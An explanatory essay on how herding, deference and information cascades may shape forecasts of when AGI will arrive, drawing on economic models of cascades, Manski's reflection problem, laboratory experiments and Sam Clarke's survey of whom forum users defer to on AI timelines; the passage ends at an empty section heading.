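# Herding, deference and information cascades in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

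## Why AI forecasts might move together

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Most published timelines have shortened since 2020, many of them at about the same time. The median forecast of all users on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. AI researchers' forecasts also moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart, though individual forecasters have at times pushed their dates back.

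Sarma and colleagues, who say that language models wrote most of their report's prose, treat surveys, forecasting markets and models of computing power as independent methods, and so take their common direction as a stronger signal. That inference is only as strong as the methods are independent. Agreement among a thousand people on a date near 2035 would be impressive if each had examined the evidence, but not if they had all heard the date on the same podcast.

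### Timelines and the people who make them

A timeline is a spread of probability over many years, but people quote it as a single year. Suppose a researcher, Ana, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Her friends will report her median, "Ana thinks 2045", and leave out that arrival in 2031 or 2090 would not astonish her.

People who repeat a forecast will probably leave out the forecaster's definition of AGI. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*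 (2026) gives the experts' median answers as a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert rated at 80%. Multiplying the two probabilities puts the chance by 2050 nearer 40% than 50%.

Several groups forecast when advanced AI will arrive. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", its term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided. Metaculus users forecast when AI will meet the site's own criteria for AGI, which are easier to meet than many definitions. Superforecasters, whom researchers select for their accuracy on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions, gave the Forecasting Research Institute a median forecast of 2047.

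Some small research groups, such as the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, build forecasting models. One milestone the group forecasts is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. Leaders of AI laboratories are among those who forecast the earliest arrival, and some expect AGI within one to four years. Much of the argument over these forecasts takes place on LessWrong and the EA Forum (the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good), where users also publish their own timelines.

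### Following someone and being persuaded by them

Ana has lunch with four colleagues, who all say advanced AI will arrive in 2030. They show her no data, but she thinks they know the field better than she does, so she starts telling people 2035.

Her *independent impression*, based only on the arguments and data she has weighed herself, is still 2045. Her *all-things-considered view*, which also gives weight to other people's beliefs, is 2035. She moved from one to the other through *deference*, which means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it, without assessing their reasons. She deferred partially, going two-thirds of the way to her colleagues' figure. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the vocabulary to a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed, where a reader complained that nobody had a word for a person's opinion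 before it took in everyone else's.

A forecast can be independent even when other people's arguments have shaped it. Suppose a colleague explains why computing power will grow faster than Ana had assumed, and she checks the argument and finds it convincing. If she then says 2035, she has a new independent impression and has deferred to nobody. Clarke (2022) made the same distinction when a reader questioned it in response to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post warning that a whole community's views might trace back to about ten people.

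In practice, it is hard to separate independent impressions from deference. Another reader of Clarke's post objected that people who hear a date along with technical reasons often adopt the date and keep the reasons as an excuse. The reasons they hear are also selective, since someone who argues for 2030 may not volunteer the case for 2060. Years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar worry, asking whether a fact he once looked up in an encyclopedia was his own impression or someone else's. So forecasters who are asked for their independent impressions will probably still defer to others somewhat, and they may not know how much.

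*Herding* is any process by which stated forecasts move closer together because people respond to each other's forecasts. Ana's lunch is an example, whatever her motive was. An *information cascade* is a special case in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies earlier choices, so no new evidence enters the public record. Ana would be in a cascade if she would have said 2030 no matter what her own work had shown, but her answer of 2035 still partly reflects her own estimate of 2045. Forum writers often use "cascade" more loosely, for any situation in which people count the same evidence several times.

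That over-counting can be large even without a strict cascade. Suppose three of Ana's four colleagues took 2030 from the fourth. A newcomer who asks all five people hears 2030 four times and 2035 once, averages them to 2031, and concludes that the experts agree. Only two of the five have worked on the question, and their own estimates, 2045 and 2030, average to about 2037. The essay *Dangers of deference* describes groups that count the same information two, three or four times in this way.

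### Five explanations

Forecasts can move together without any herding at all, so it helps to have the rival explanations side by side.

*Common evidence* is an event that many people see and respond to separately. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The preview's time horizon at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the April figure and close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was predicting for the end of the year. Two forecasters who have never heard of each other could both reasonably shorten their timelines in response.

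*Shared inputs* are datasets, models or reports that several forecasts rely on. METR's chart is one of them, though it is easily mistaken for common evidence. Mythos's abilities are common evidence because they are a fact about the world, but METR's figure is one organisation's measurement of them, and if it is off, so is every forecast built on it. Estimates within a single forecast can also share inputs. In its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated when the automated coder would arrive from time horizons, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up engineers, and it got nearly the same date each time. Kokotajlo called the agreement independent and grew somewhat more confident. But all three estimates use the same model of how AI capability grows, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views when they chose the parameters,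 though they tried not to look at the results.

*Deference* made a forecast later in the same document. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, after a correction, that the extra speed engineers gain from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months because he was "partly deferring" to two researchers he respects. He put the speed-up at twofold now and twentyfold when the automated coder arrives, so the slower doubling delays that milestone by roughly six months. Deference moves forecasts towards the views of people the forecaster trusts, and those people may well have longer timelines.

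*Social or financial pressure* changes what people say, and perhaps only later what they think. Ana might still believe 2045 but say 2035 because her employer raises money on short timelines, or because people at parties respond awkwardly to 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with stakes in AI companies may have reason to push prices on forecasting markets, and that long-range questions attract so few traders that a wealthy trader could move the price. Pressure can also come from dislike. A commenter under Clarke's post suggested that when a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says current methods cannot reach AGI, people who do not take him seriously may shorten their timelines in response.

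*Selection* can shift a group's median forecast without anyone changing their mind. If five people in a group of ten say 2035 and five say 2055, the median is 2045. If two of the 2055 people then lose interest and leave, and three newcomers who already believe 2035 join because the topic now seems urgent, the median becomes 2035. Comparing the same individuals over time guards against this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded in both 2025 and 2026 to a question about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and newcomers cannot account for either rise.

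Each explanation, if it worked alone, would leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Who moves | In what order | Do isolated groups move too? | Does the spread shrink? | Can people give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common evidence | Everyone who follows the field | Together, soon after the event | Yes | Not necessarily; people may read the event differently | Yes, and they cite the event |
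| Shared inputs | Everyone who builds on the input | After someone revises the input | Only if they use the same input | Yes, among its users | Yes, but the reasons lead back to one source |
| Deference | People who trust the person they follow | The trusted person first, followers later | No | Yes, towards the trusted person's figure | Often only a name, or borrowed arguments |
| Social or financial pressure | People with standing or money at risk | After the norm or the stakes change | No, unless they face similar pressure | In public, yes; in anonymous answers, less | Yes, but private reasons may differ |
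| Selection | No individual; only the group's median | As members come and go | No, unless their membership shifts too | Inside the group, yes; outside it, no | Yes, often long-held ones |

Real cases are messier than the table, and several of its columns are weaker tests than they look.

Laboratory leaders see new models early, so everyone else could shorten their timelines two months after the leaders do without deferring to them. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, and the public learned of it on 7 April. For those six weeks, insiders could have been updating their forecasts on evidence that outsiders did not yet have. Outsiders who later updated on the same evidence would have seemed to follow the insiders, even if they had ignored what the insiders said.

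The wide spread between forecasters also doesn't rule out herding. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings. These findings are hard to reconcile with a strict cascade, in which everyone copies the leaders, but are consistent with milder herding. If everyone gave one-fifth weight to a famous person's forecast of 2030, a group's median would move from 2055 to 2050, while the gaps between its members would shrink by only a fifth, which a survey could easily miss.

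### The reflection problem

A researcher who has only forecasts and their dates cannot work out which explanation is right, however much data there is. The economist Charles Manski called the general difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, considered a researcher who sees how people in a population behave and wants to know whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. In a later lecture, Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explained the name with the example of an observer who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. The observer cannot tell whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or both respond to something else. Watching for longer does not help, because answering the question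 requires some knowledge of optics.

A little algebra shows why it is hard to tell herding from shared evidence in AI timelines. Suppose a new model appears, and the evidence alone would bring everyone's date forward by E years. Suppose each person also moves by some fraction b of the group's average movement, M, because they are watching one another. Then M = E + bM, which gives M = E/(1 − b). If the average moves by ten years, the evidence may have been worth ten years with no herding (b = 0), five years with b = 0.5, or two years with b = 0.8. The observed shift is the same in all three cases. Manski's 1991 working paper proves, for a linear model of this kind, that if a person's group determines the evidence they have, b cannot be worked out from any amount of data on behaviour. People who follow AI news are roughly in that position, since they all see the same releases.

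The researcher also has to know in advance who belongs to whose group, and Manski shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal this either. For AI timelines, nobody has mapped who reads whom, and one person may work at a laboratory, post on LessWrong and forecast on Metaculus.

Manski took no stand on whether social influence is common. He thought that economists who doubted it and sociologists who saw it everywhere could keep disagreeing indefinitely because data on behaviour could not readily settle the matter. People who think the AI world is an echo chamber and people who think the evidence is just very strong could do the same, since both can cite the same falling median forecasts. Making progress would take other kinds of information. Manski lists controlled experiments that randomly assign people to groups, and people's own explanations of their behaviour. Evidence from groups that really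 had little contact with one another would also help.

None of this directly shows whether short timelines are correct, since people can copy true beliefs as well as false ones. One commenter under Clarke's post remembered asking more than a dozen people, around 2018, why they expected AI to pass a certain threshold soon. Almost none could explain. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and when the commenter found a couple of those people, they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. The commenter no longer recalls what the threshold was, so nobody can check the story, but by this account Hassabis was right and AI passed it about a year later. The people the commenter asked were right too, but their answers weren't a dozen separate pieces of evidence, because most of them were repeating what others had told them.

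## Models of copying, and laboratory tests of them

The dates on people's forecasts can't show who copied whom, so economists have also studied copying with models. They assume a rule for how people respond to each other, work out what a group following the rule would do, and then test this in laboratories, where they control what each person sees. In these models, copying can lead a group of sensible people to the wrong answer, but only under certain conditions. AI timelines meet some of these conditions better than others.

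### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. It describes people deciding one after another whether to adopt a new behaviour, but it works for any yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and Ana, Ben, Chloe and a long line of others answer aloud in turn. Each has studied the question alone, and each person's study has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, whether or not anyone else's does. They hear the earlier answers but not the reasons.

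Ana goes first, so she says whatever her study suggests. Suppose she says yes. Ben can tell that her study pointed to yes, and if his did too, he also says yes. If his pointed to no, the two studies cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Chloe has heard Ana and Ben both say yes, but her own study points to no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of two yeses was 59.5%. This is the sum of a 49% chance that both studies pointed to yes and a 10.5% chance that Ana's pointed to yes, Ben's pointed to no and his coin came up yes. If the true answer is no, the chance of two yeses was 19.5%. Chloe's own result had a 30% chance if the answer is yes and a 70% chance if it is no. The probability of yes is therefore (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7), or about 57%, so she says yes despite her own study.

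Chloe would also have said yes if her study had agreed with the others, so the fourth person can't infer from her answer what she found. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as Chloe and says yes too, as does everyone after that.

If Ana and Ben disagree, their answers cancel, and Chloe decides as if she were first. So after two people, the group has a 59.5% chance of having locked into the right answer, a 19.5% chance of having locked into the wrong one, and a 21% chance of starting over. The odds are the same at every restart, so the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or 24.7%. A group of ten would avoid a cascade only about once in 2,500 tries.

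A secret ballot would work far better. If 100 people each wrote down what their own study suggested, the majority would be wrong less than twice in 100,000 tries. In a cascade, a hundred yeses carry no more evidence than the first two, so a listener should be only about 75% confident. Ana alone was already right 70% of the time, so the group has gained very little by listening to one another.

Banerjee independently reached similar conclusions in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), which gives a starker example. A hundred people must choose between restaurants A and B, and what everybody knows favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so she falls back on what everybody knows and also goes to A. Everyone else does the same, even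 though the tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everybody after them. Her choice was sensible for her but harmed the 98 people behind her. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.

Stubborn people would help in the AGI example too. If Ben, and anyone later in his position, backed his own study instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 24.7% to 15.5%. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about overconfident people, who overrate their own evidence and so reveal it to everyone else. By this logic, a forecaster who pays little attention to what others in AI think may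 help them, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

A slightly better-informed first speaker makes the group less accurate. If Ana's study had a 71% chance of being right and everyone knew it, Ben would follow her even when his own study disagreed, and so would everyone after him. The whole group would then be right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when Ana is no better informed than the others. The 2021 review calls such people fashion leaders. It notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones. People who take up AI forecasting today probably hear from the field's senior figures first.

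Cascades are also easy to break, because everyone in one knows how little evidence started it. If somebody published a single new study, no better than Ana's, that pointed to no, the next person whose own study pointed to no would say no. Cascades fit the history of AI timelines rather badly. A cascade would have frozen the group at one answer, but the median forecasts have kept moving. It would also have had many chances to collapse since 2020, because new AI models come out every few weeks. However, much of the news seemed to favour shorter timelines, and news that agrees with a cascade doesn't break it.

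### Which forecasts can cascade

A cascade can start only if people's answers hide most of what they know, as a yes or a no does. Suppose the same people give probabilities instead. Ana says 70%. Ben, whose study agrees with hers, says 84%. Chloe, whose study disagrees, goes back down to 70%, so anyone listening can work out what she found, and no cascade starts. More generally, according to the 2021 review, cascades do not occur as long as a small change in a person's private evidence would change what they say.

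Most published timelines meet this condition reasonably well. A forecaster can respond to a disappointing experiment by moving a median from 2050 to 2052 without departing from the consensus. Strict cascades therefore seem unlikely among people who publish whole distributions, although they may still rely a good deal on each other's forecasts.

Rounding weakens this protection. Suppose people can answer only yes, no or fifty-fifty, and lose points equal to the square of their answer's distance from the truth, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Ana's study points to yes, but she expects to lose 0.3 points if she says yes and only 0.25 if she says fifty-fifty. She therefore says fifty-fifty, as she would have if her study had pointed to no. The next person learns nothing from her answer and says fifty-fifty for the same reason, as does everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review reports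 calculations in which adding two options (25% and 75%) cuts the group's typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if each private study is right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three. Private evidence about AGI is probably weak, and people like round years, so a hundred answers of "2040" may contain less information than they seem to.

Herding also depends on how people earn credit. In Banerjee's model, people herd even though they can pick any number along a line, because only the exact right number is rewarded. A forecaster who hopes to be remembered for naming the year AGI arrives has some reason to pick a year that others have already picked. Scoring forecasters on how far off they were removes that reason.

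Giving reasons also protects against cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see each other's evidence as well as their choices. A long enough run of contrary evidence then always changes the group's behaviour, because even people who follow the crowd reveal their own evidence. Detailed timeline reports resemble this second model, at least for those who read them. A reader who thinks the AI Futures Project has overestimated how fast AI capability grows can change that assumption and see how the date moves. But few people who repeat a date have gone through the parameters behind it, and they often pass on little more than the date itself.

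Describing timelines as "short" or "long" can obscure a person's actual forecast. Suppose Ana's median is 2045, which could count as either, and someone asks whether she has short timelines. If she says yes because most people in the room seem to have them, the others don't learn her median, and the next person to arrive will count her as one more person with short timelines.

Career choices reveal even less about what people believe. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and someone who gives it 80% might both leave a biology PhD to work on AI safety, and their friends would see only that two people left biology. These choices are public, require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and they resemble the adopt-or-reject decisions in the original model. So if cascades exist anywhere in the AI world, they are probably more common in career choices than in published forecasts.

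Career choices are also hard to interpret because people want different things. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, extended the theory to people with different preferences. They found that a group can reach a point where no one can learn anything decisive from past choices, and people keep splitting between two options indefinitely. If some biologists switch to AI because they expect AGI soon and others because the pay is better, an observer can't tell from the number of switchers which reason is becoming more common.

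Smith and Sørensen also showed that whether a group must eventually discover the truth depends on whether there is a limit to how strong one person's private evidence can be. If there is a limit, as with the 70% studies above, the group can settle permanently on the wrong answer. Without one, someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd. When that person disagrees with the crowd, others give the disagreement weight because they know that only someone with very strong evidence would do so.

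In AI forecasting, the people most likely to have such strong evidence are probably laboratory employees who have used models that the public hasn't seen. But they may have learned little about 2045 from those models, even if they have learned a lot about the next six months, and their employer may not let them explain their views. The guarantee of eventual learning also has no deadline. According to the 2021 review, learning can be so slow that it looks the same as learning that has stopped, and no data could distinguish strong evidence that is extremely rare from evidence that never comes. The theorem is therefore of limited use to someone deciding whether to believe a forecast of 2035.

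Forecasters may herd even when they state their forecasts as precise numbers. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) respond to the objection that herds disappear once investors can choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. In the early models, each person has to act when their turn comes. When Chari and Kehoe let investors decide when to act, herds reappear. Forecasters also choose when to publish. A careful one may wait to see what others publish before committing to a date, and if all the careful ones wait, the only published dates come from people who were in a hurry.

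### Counting one opinion several times

Copying can distort a group's average even when there is no cascade and nobody ignores their own evidence. Suppose five equally well-informed people estimate that AGI will arrive in 2030, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2060. The average is 2045. The person who said 2030 is famous, so the other four each move halfway towards 2030. The estimates are now 2030, 2035, 2037.5, 2040 and 2045. The average has fallen to 2037.5 and the range has halved from 30 years to 15, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

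The famous person's original opinion now makes up 60% of the average of the five estimates, and each of the others makes up 10%, though a newcomer who averaged them would think that each person counted for a fifth. If everyone meets again next month and the four move halfway again, the average becomes 2033.75 and the famous person's share rises to 80%. The first move might have been reasonable if the four thought the famous person knew more than they did. The second is harder to defend, because they had already taken that opinion into account.

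DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this second mistake persuasion bias: people fail to allow for the possibility that what they hear repeats what they have already heard. Anyone who counted 2030 four times after talking to Ana's lunch companions would be making this mistake. To avoid it, they would have to know where each companion got the date, and the companions may no longer remember. In the paper's model, a person's influence on the group depends on both how accurate and how well connected they are.

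Forecasts can converge without changing the average. If each of the five had moved halfway towards the group's average of 2045, the range would also have halved, but the average would have stayed at 2045. So a shrinking spread may be a sign that people are listening to each other, but a researcher would also need to know who moved, and towards whom, to tell whether one person had drawn everyone else towards their forecast.

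The model has another consequence that might be easier to look for. DeMarzo and colleagues show that when people keep repeating themselves to each other, their opinions on many separate issues come to fall along a single line, like the left-right spectrum in politics. Among AI forecasters, someone's median date for AGI would then also predict their views on regulation, on the danger from AI and on whether current methods are enough. Some of these views are logically connected, so finding them together wouldn't prove much. It would be stronger evidence if someone's timeline predicted their opinion on an unrelated question.

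### Copying to protect a reputation

Everyone in the models so far wants to be right. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, considered managers who mainly want to look competent, and showed that they may ignore their own information and copy each other's investments. Some managers are smart and some are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Smart managers tend to agree because their information reflects the same truth, while the others receive random noise. A manager who contradicts a colleague therefore looks less likely to be smart. If both make the same bad investment, onlookers may conclude that even smart people got it wrong. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in a set of lecture slides titled *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame".

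Scharfstein and Stein thought this required smart managers to make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it does not. Suppose everyone gives a project a 55% chance of success. The first manager invests, which reveals that her private evidence was favorable. The second manager has equally strong evidence that the project is bad, which brings the chance of success back to 55%. If onlookers assumed the second manager's choice reflected her evidence, she would look better by investing, since that choice is more likely to turn out right. So she invests whether her evidence is favorable or not, and onlookers learn nothing from her choice. Scharfstein and Stein missed this because they set the starting odds at the exact point where the second manager is indifferent between investing and not investing.

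Everyone sees whether these managers' projects made money, but someone who forecasts AGI in 2045 may retire before anyone can tell how good the forecast was. Until then, colleagues can judge only whether it sounds reasonable, and they may find a forecast more reasonable when it is close to their own. So the pressure to conform could be greater for AGI forecasters than for the managers in the models. Forecasters can reduce this pressure by also making predictions that others can check soon, such as METR's time horizon at the end of the year.

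Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them, and others who "ride the herd" to prove that they are good. Reputation can also push people apart. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), forecasters who want to seem well informed are tempted to shade their forecasts towards what people already expect, but in a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, they exaggerate their differences. Suppose nine forecasters have said 2045. A tenth who agrees can win at most 10% of the credit, but one who says 2038 wins outright if AGI arrives before the middle of 2041.

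Podcasts and social media probably reward the tenth forecaster, since a guest who agrees with the median has less to discuss. A cautious organisation may reward the other nine. With both incentives, the spread of public forecasts could be wider or narrower than the spread of private beliefs. An extreme forecast also doesn't prove independence, since the tenth forecaster chose 2038 by looking at what the other nine had said.

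### What people do in experiments

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with students. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random without saying which. Each student in turn privately drew a ball from it and then announced which urn they thought it was. A correct answer paid $2. Each ball had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the right urn, so the setup was nearly the same as the line of people answering about 2040. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier answers were lopsided enough to justify one, and some settled on the wrong urn.

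Later experiments suggest that people rely on their own evidence more than the model assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments of this kind and found that participants typically went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one. Chloe's odds were 57 to 43, so a typical participant in her place would have stuck with no, and the people after her would have learned something from her answer. But the 2021 review cites field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which even financial professionals followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own evidence.

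The review also describes an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), who set up separate online music markets where people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. Each market offered the same songs, but the popularity rankings in different markets had only a very low positive correlation. Early downloads seem to have mattered a great deal. The most popular forecast date for advanced AI might also have been different if the discussion from 2020 had started with a different essay or podcast guest, but nobody can rerun that history.

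A timeline forecast is a number, rather than a choice between fixed options as in the urn and download studies. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate numbers, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts, they saw nobody else's answers on some questions, the group's average on others, and everyone's answers on the rest.

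When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become noticeably more accurate. The true answer tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, which made the range a misleading guide to the uncertainty. The students also became more confident. If AI forecasters respond to each other in the same way, a narrow range of dates and high confidence are poor evidence that the group knows when AGI will arrive.

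In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that social influence did not always make estimates less accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, for estimation tasks such as judging the calories in a meal from a photograph. Everyone answered once alone and then revised twice. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of a few neighbours, and everyone had the same number of neighbours. In others, everyone saw the answer of one central person. In a third set of groups, people saw no one else's answers.

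In the groups without a centre, the average became more accurate because people whose first answers were good tended to revise them less, so the average moved towards their answers. In the groups with a centre, the average generally improved if the central person's estimate lay on the same side of it as the truth, and got worse if the estimate lay on the other side.

The five forecasters with the famous colleague are in the second kind of group. Their average moved from 2045 to 2037.5. Copying the colleague will have brought the average closer to the truth if AGI arrives before early 2041, and further from it otherwise. The experiment suggests that the damage comes mainly from everyone listening to the same person, and that a forecaster who wants to learn from others would do better to consult several people who don't all listen to each other.

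How far this applies to AGI forecasts depends on why the better-informed people moved less. Someone who has counted calories for years has some idea of how good their guesses are, because they have often checked the label. Nobody has ever checked a guess about when AGI will arrive, so a forecaster who won't revise their forecast may know more than everyone else, may be stubborn, or may have heard their own view from so many friends that it feels certain. In the last case, the confident people are the ones who have already copied the most, and a group that moves towards them will count the same opinion again.

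Becker and colleagues could also compare each person's later answers with a first answer given before anyone had influenced them. AI forecasting lacks this baseline, because most people who forecast AGI had heard other people's dates long before they wrote down their own. An experimenter could get closer to it by recruiting people who know little about AI, asking them for a year, showing them what famous researchers think and asking again. That would measure how far people move when they see an expert's date, but whether they had moved in the right direction would remain unknown until AGI arrived. The experiment would also be limited to people whose forecasts matter least, because they know little about AI.

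## Whom people say they follow, and what they think others believe

In October 2022 Sam Clarke, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered.

Clarke had announced the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, and suspected that few people who quote a timeline have worked one out. Clarke worried that this would cause over-counting, that friends who talk mostly to each other might settle on the same date without good reason, and that people who never say how they defer never have to check whether their approach makes sense. One reader had spent a year asking people where their timelines came from and found that they often gave no answer.

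### Ninety-one answers

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports that the two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. Respondents gave each of these at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers.

Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list, and they named Cotra at least about four times as often.

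A simple count weights first and third choices equally, so Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top. Cotra's lead therefore didn't come from people listing her as a lower choice.

Clarke and a colleague then grouped the names by shared assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in an Open Philanthropy cluster, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. In *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary says people belong together if they have written a report together or have repeatedly expressed similar views in public. Someone who lists Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky seems to have three advisers, but has something closer to one if all three rely on the same report. The grouping could also exaggerate the overlap, since people who agree in public may have reached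 their views separately.

The results may mean that a handful of people supplied much of what this community believed about timelines. If Cotra changed her mind, many other people would probably change their dates at about the same time, and an observer might mistake those changes for independent updates. Respondents also gave less weight than Clarke expected to Metaculus and to the AI Impacts surveys, which combine many people's forecasts. When a community relies so heavily on so few individuals, one person's mistake is less likely to be offset by other people's forecasts.

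But the results also look fairly healthy. Clarke had expected fewer people to answer "myself" and a less varied list of names. The people at the top of the list also disagreed with each other. One respondent remembered Cotra's date as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away, so people who followed Cotra would give later dates than people who followed Kokotajlo.

It's hard to know how many of the "myself" answers to believe. The respondent who remembered those dates had probably answered "inside view" (the forums' term for an independent impression), but was no longer sure. The respondent described that view as mostly confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from spending time with a particular group. The respondent had absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates anyway, but would have given them less weight if seeing them for the first time.

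Clarke suspected that people with their own views had been keener to take part, because having an inside view is "cool". A commenter replied that this pressure could affect even anonymous answers, since people may not like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. The commenter suggested renaming the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"

Some people may have made the opposite mistake. In the 2022 post, Clarke gives the example of someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and gets a median of 2030. That person could reasonably answer "Cotra", because the model is hers, or "myself", because they chose the numbers. Clarke acknowledges that respondents probably treated such cases differently. They may also have had different ideas of deferring, which, as one commenter pointed out, could mean adopting someone's probability outright or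 only moving towards it.

The answers also leave out how much weight each name carried. If Ana relies on her own work for 95% of her view and Ben relies on his for 40%, both might write "myself, Cotra, Kokotajlo". Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can use them to tell whom the named people followed in turn. Clarke thought that some of the less popular names on the list were deferring to the popular ones. If so, there was more deference than the count shows. One reader had hoped that the survey would catch "deference cycles", in which Ana follows Ben, Ben follows Chloe and Chloe follows Ana, but that would have required the respondents' names as well as the names they gave.

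Anyone on the two forums could respond, so the 91 respondents may not represent even the forums' users, let alone AI researchers or laboratory staff. Another reader noted that when the research group Epoch did its own weighting of timelines, it relied more on Metaculus and a forecasting team called Samotsvety, and less on Cotra.

No later survey seems to have asked the same question, and the answers would probably differ now. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, because they understand the arguments she finds most important and have much more practical experience with frontier systems. So anyone who still follows Cotra is partly following those engineers, perhaps without knowing it.

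A commenter under Clarke's 2022 post suggested showing people someone else's probability and checking whether they respond to it as they should. Under a simple rule for combining opinions, participants who started with no evidence of their own about a claim's truth should multiply their odds by the other person's. Suppose Ana and Ben each give AGI by 2040 a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying gives 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. That increase is right if they worked separately, but if both got their 60% from Cotra, they should stay at 60%, because multiplying would count Cotra's estimate twice.

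### Eight curves drawn in private

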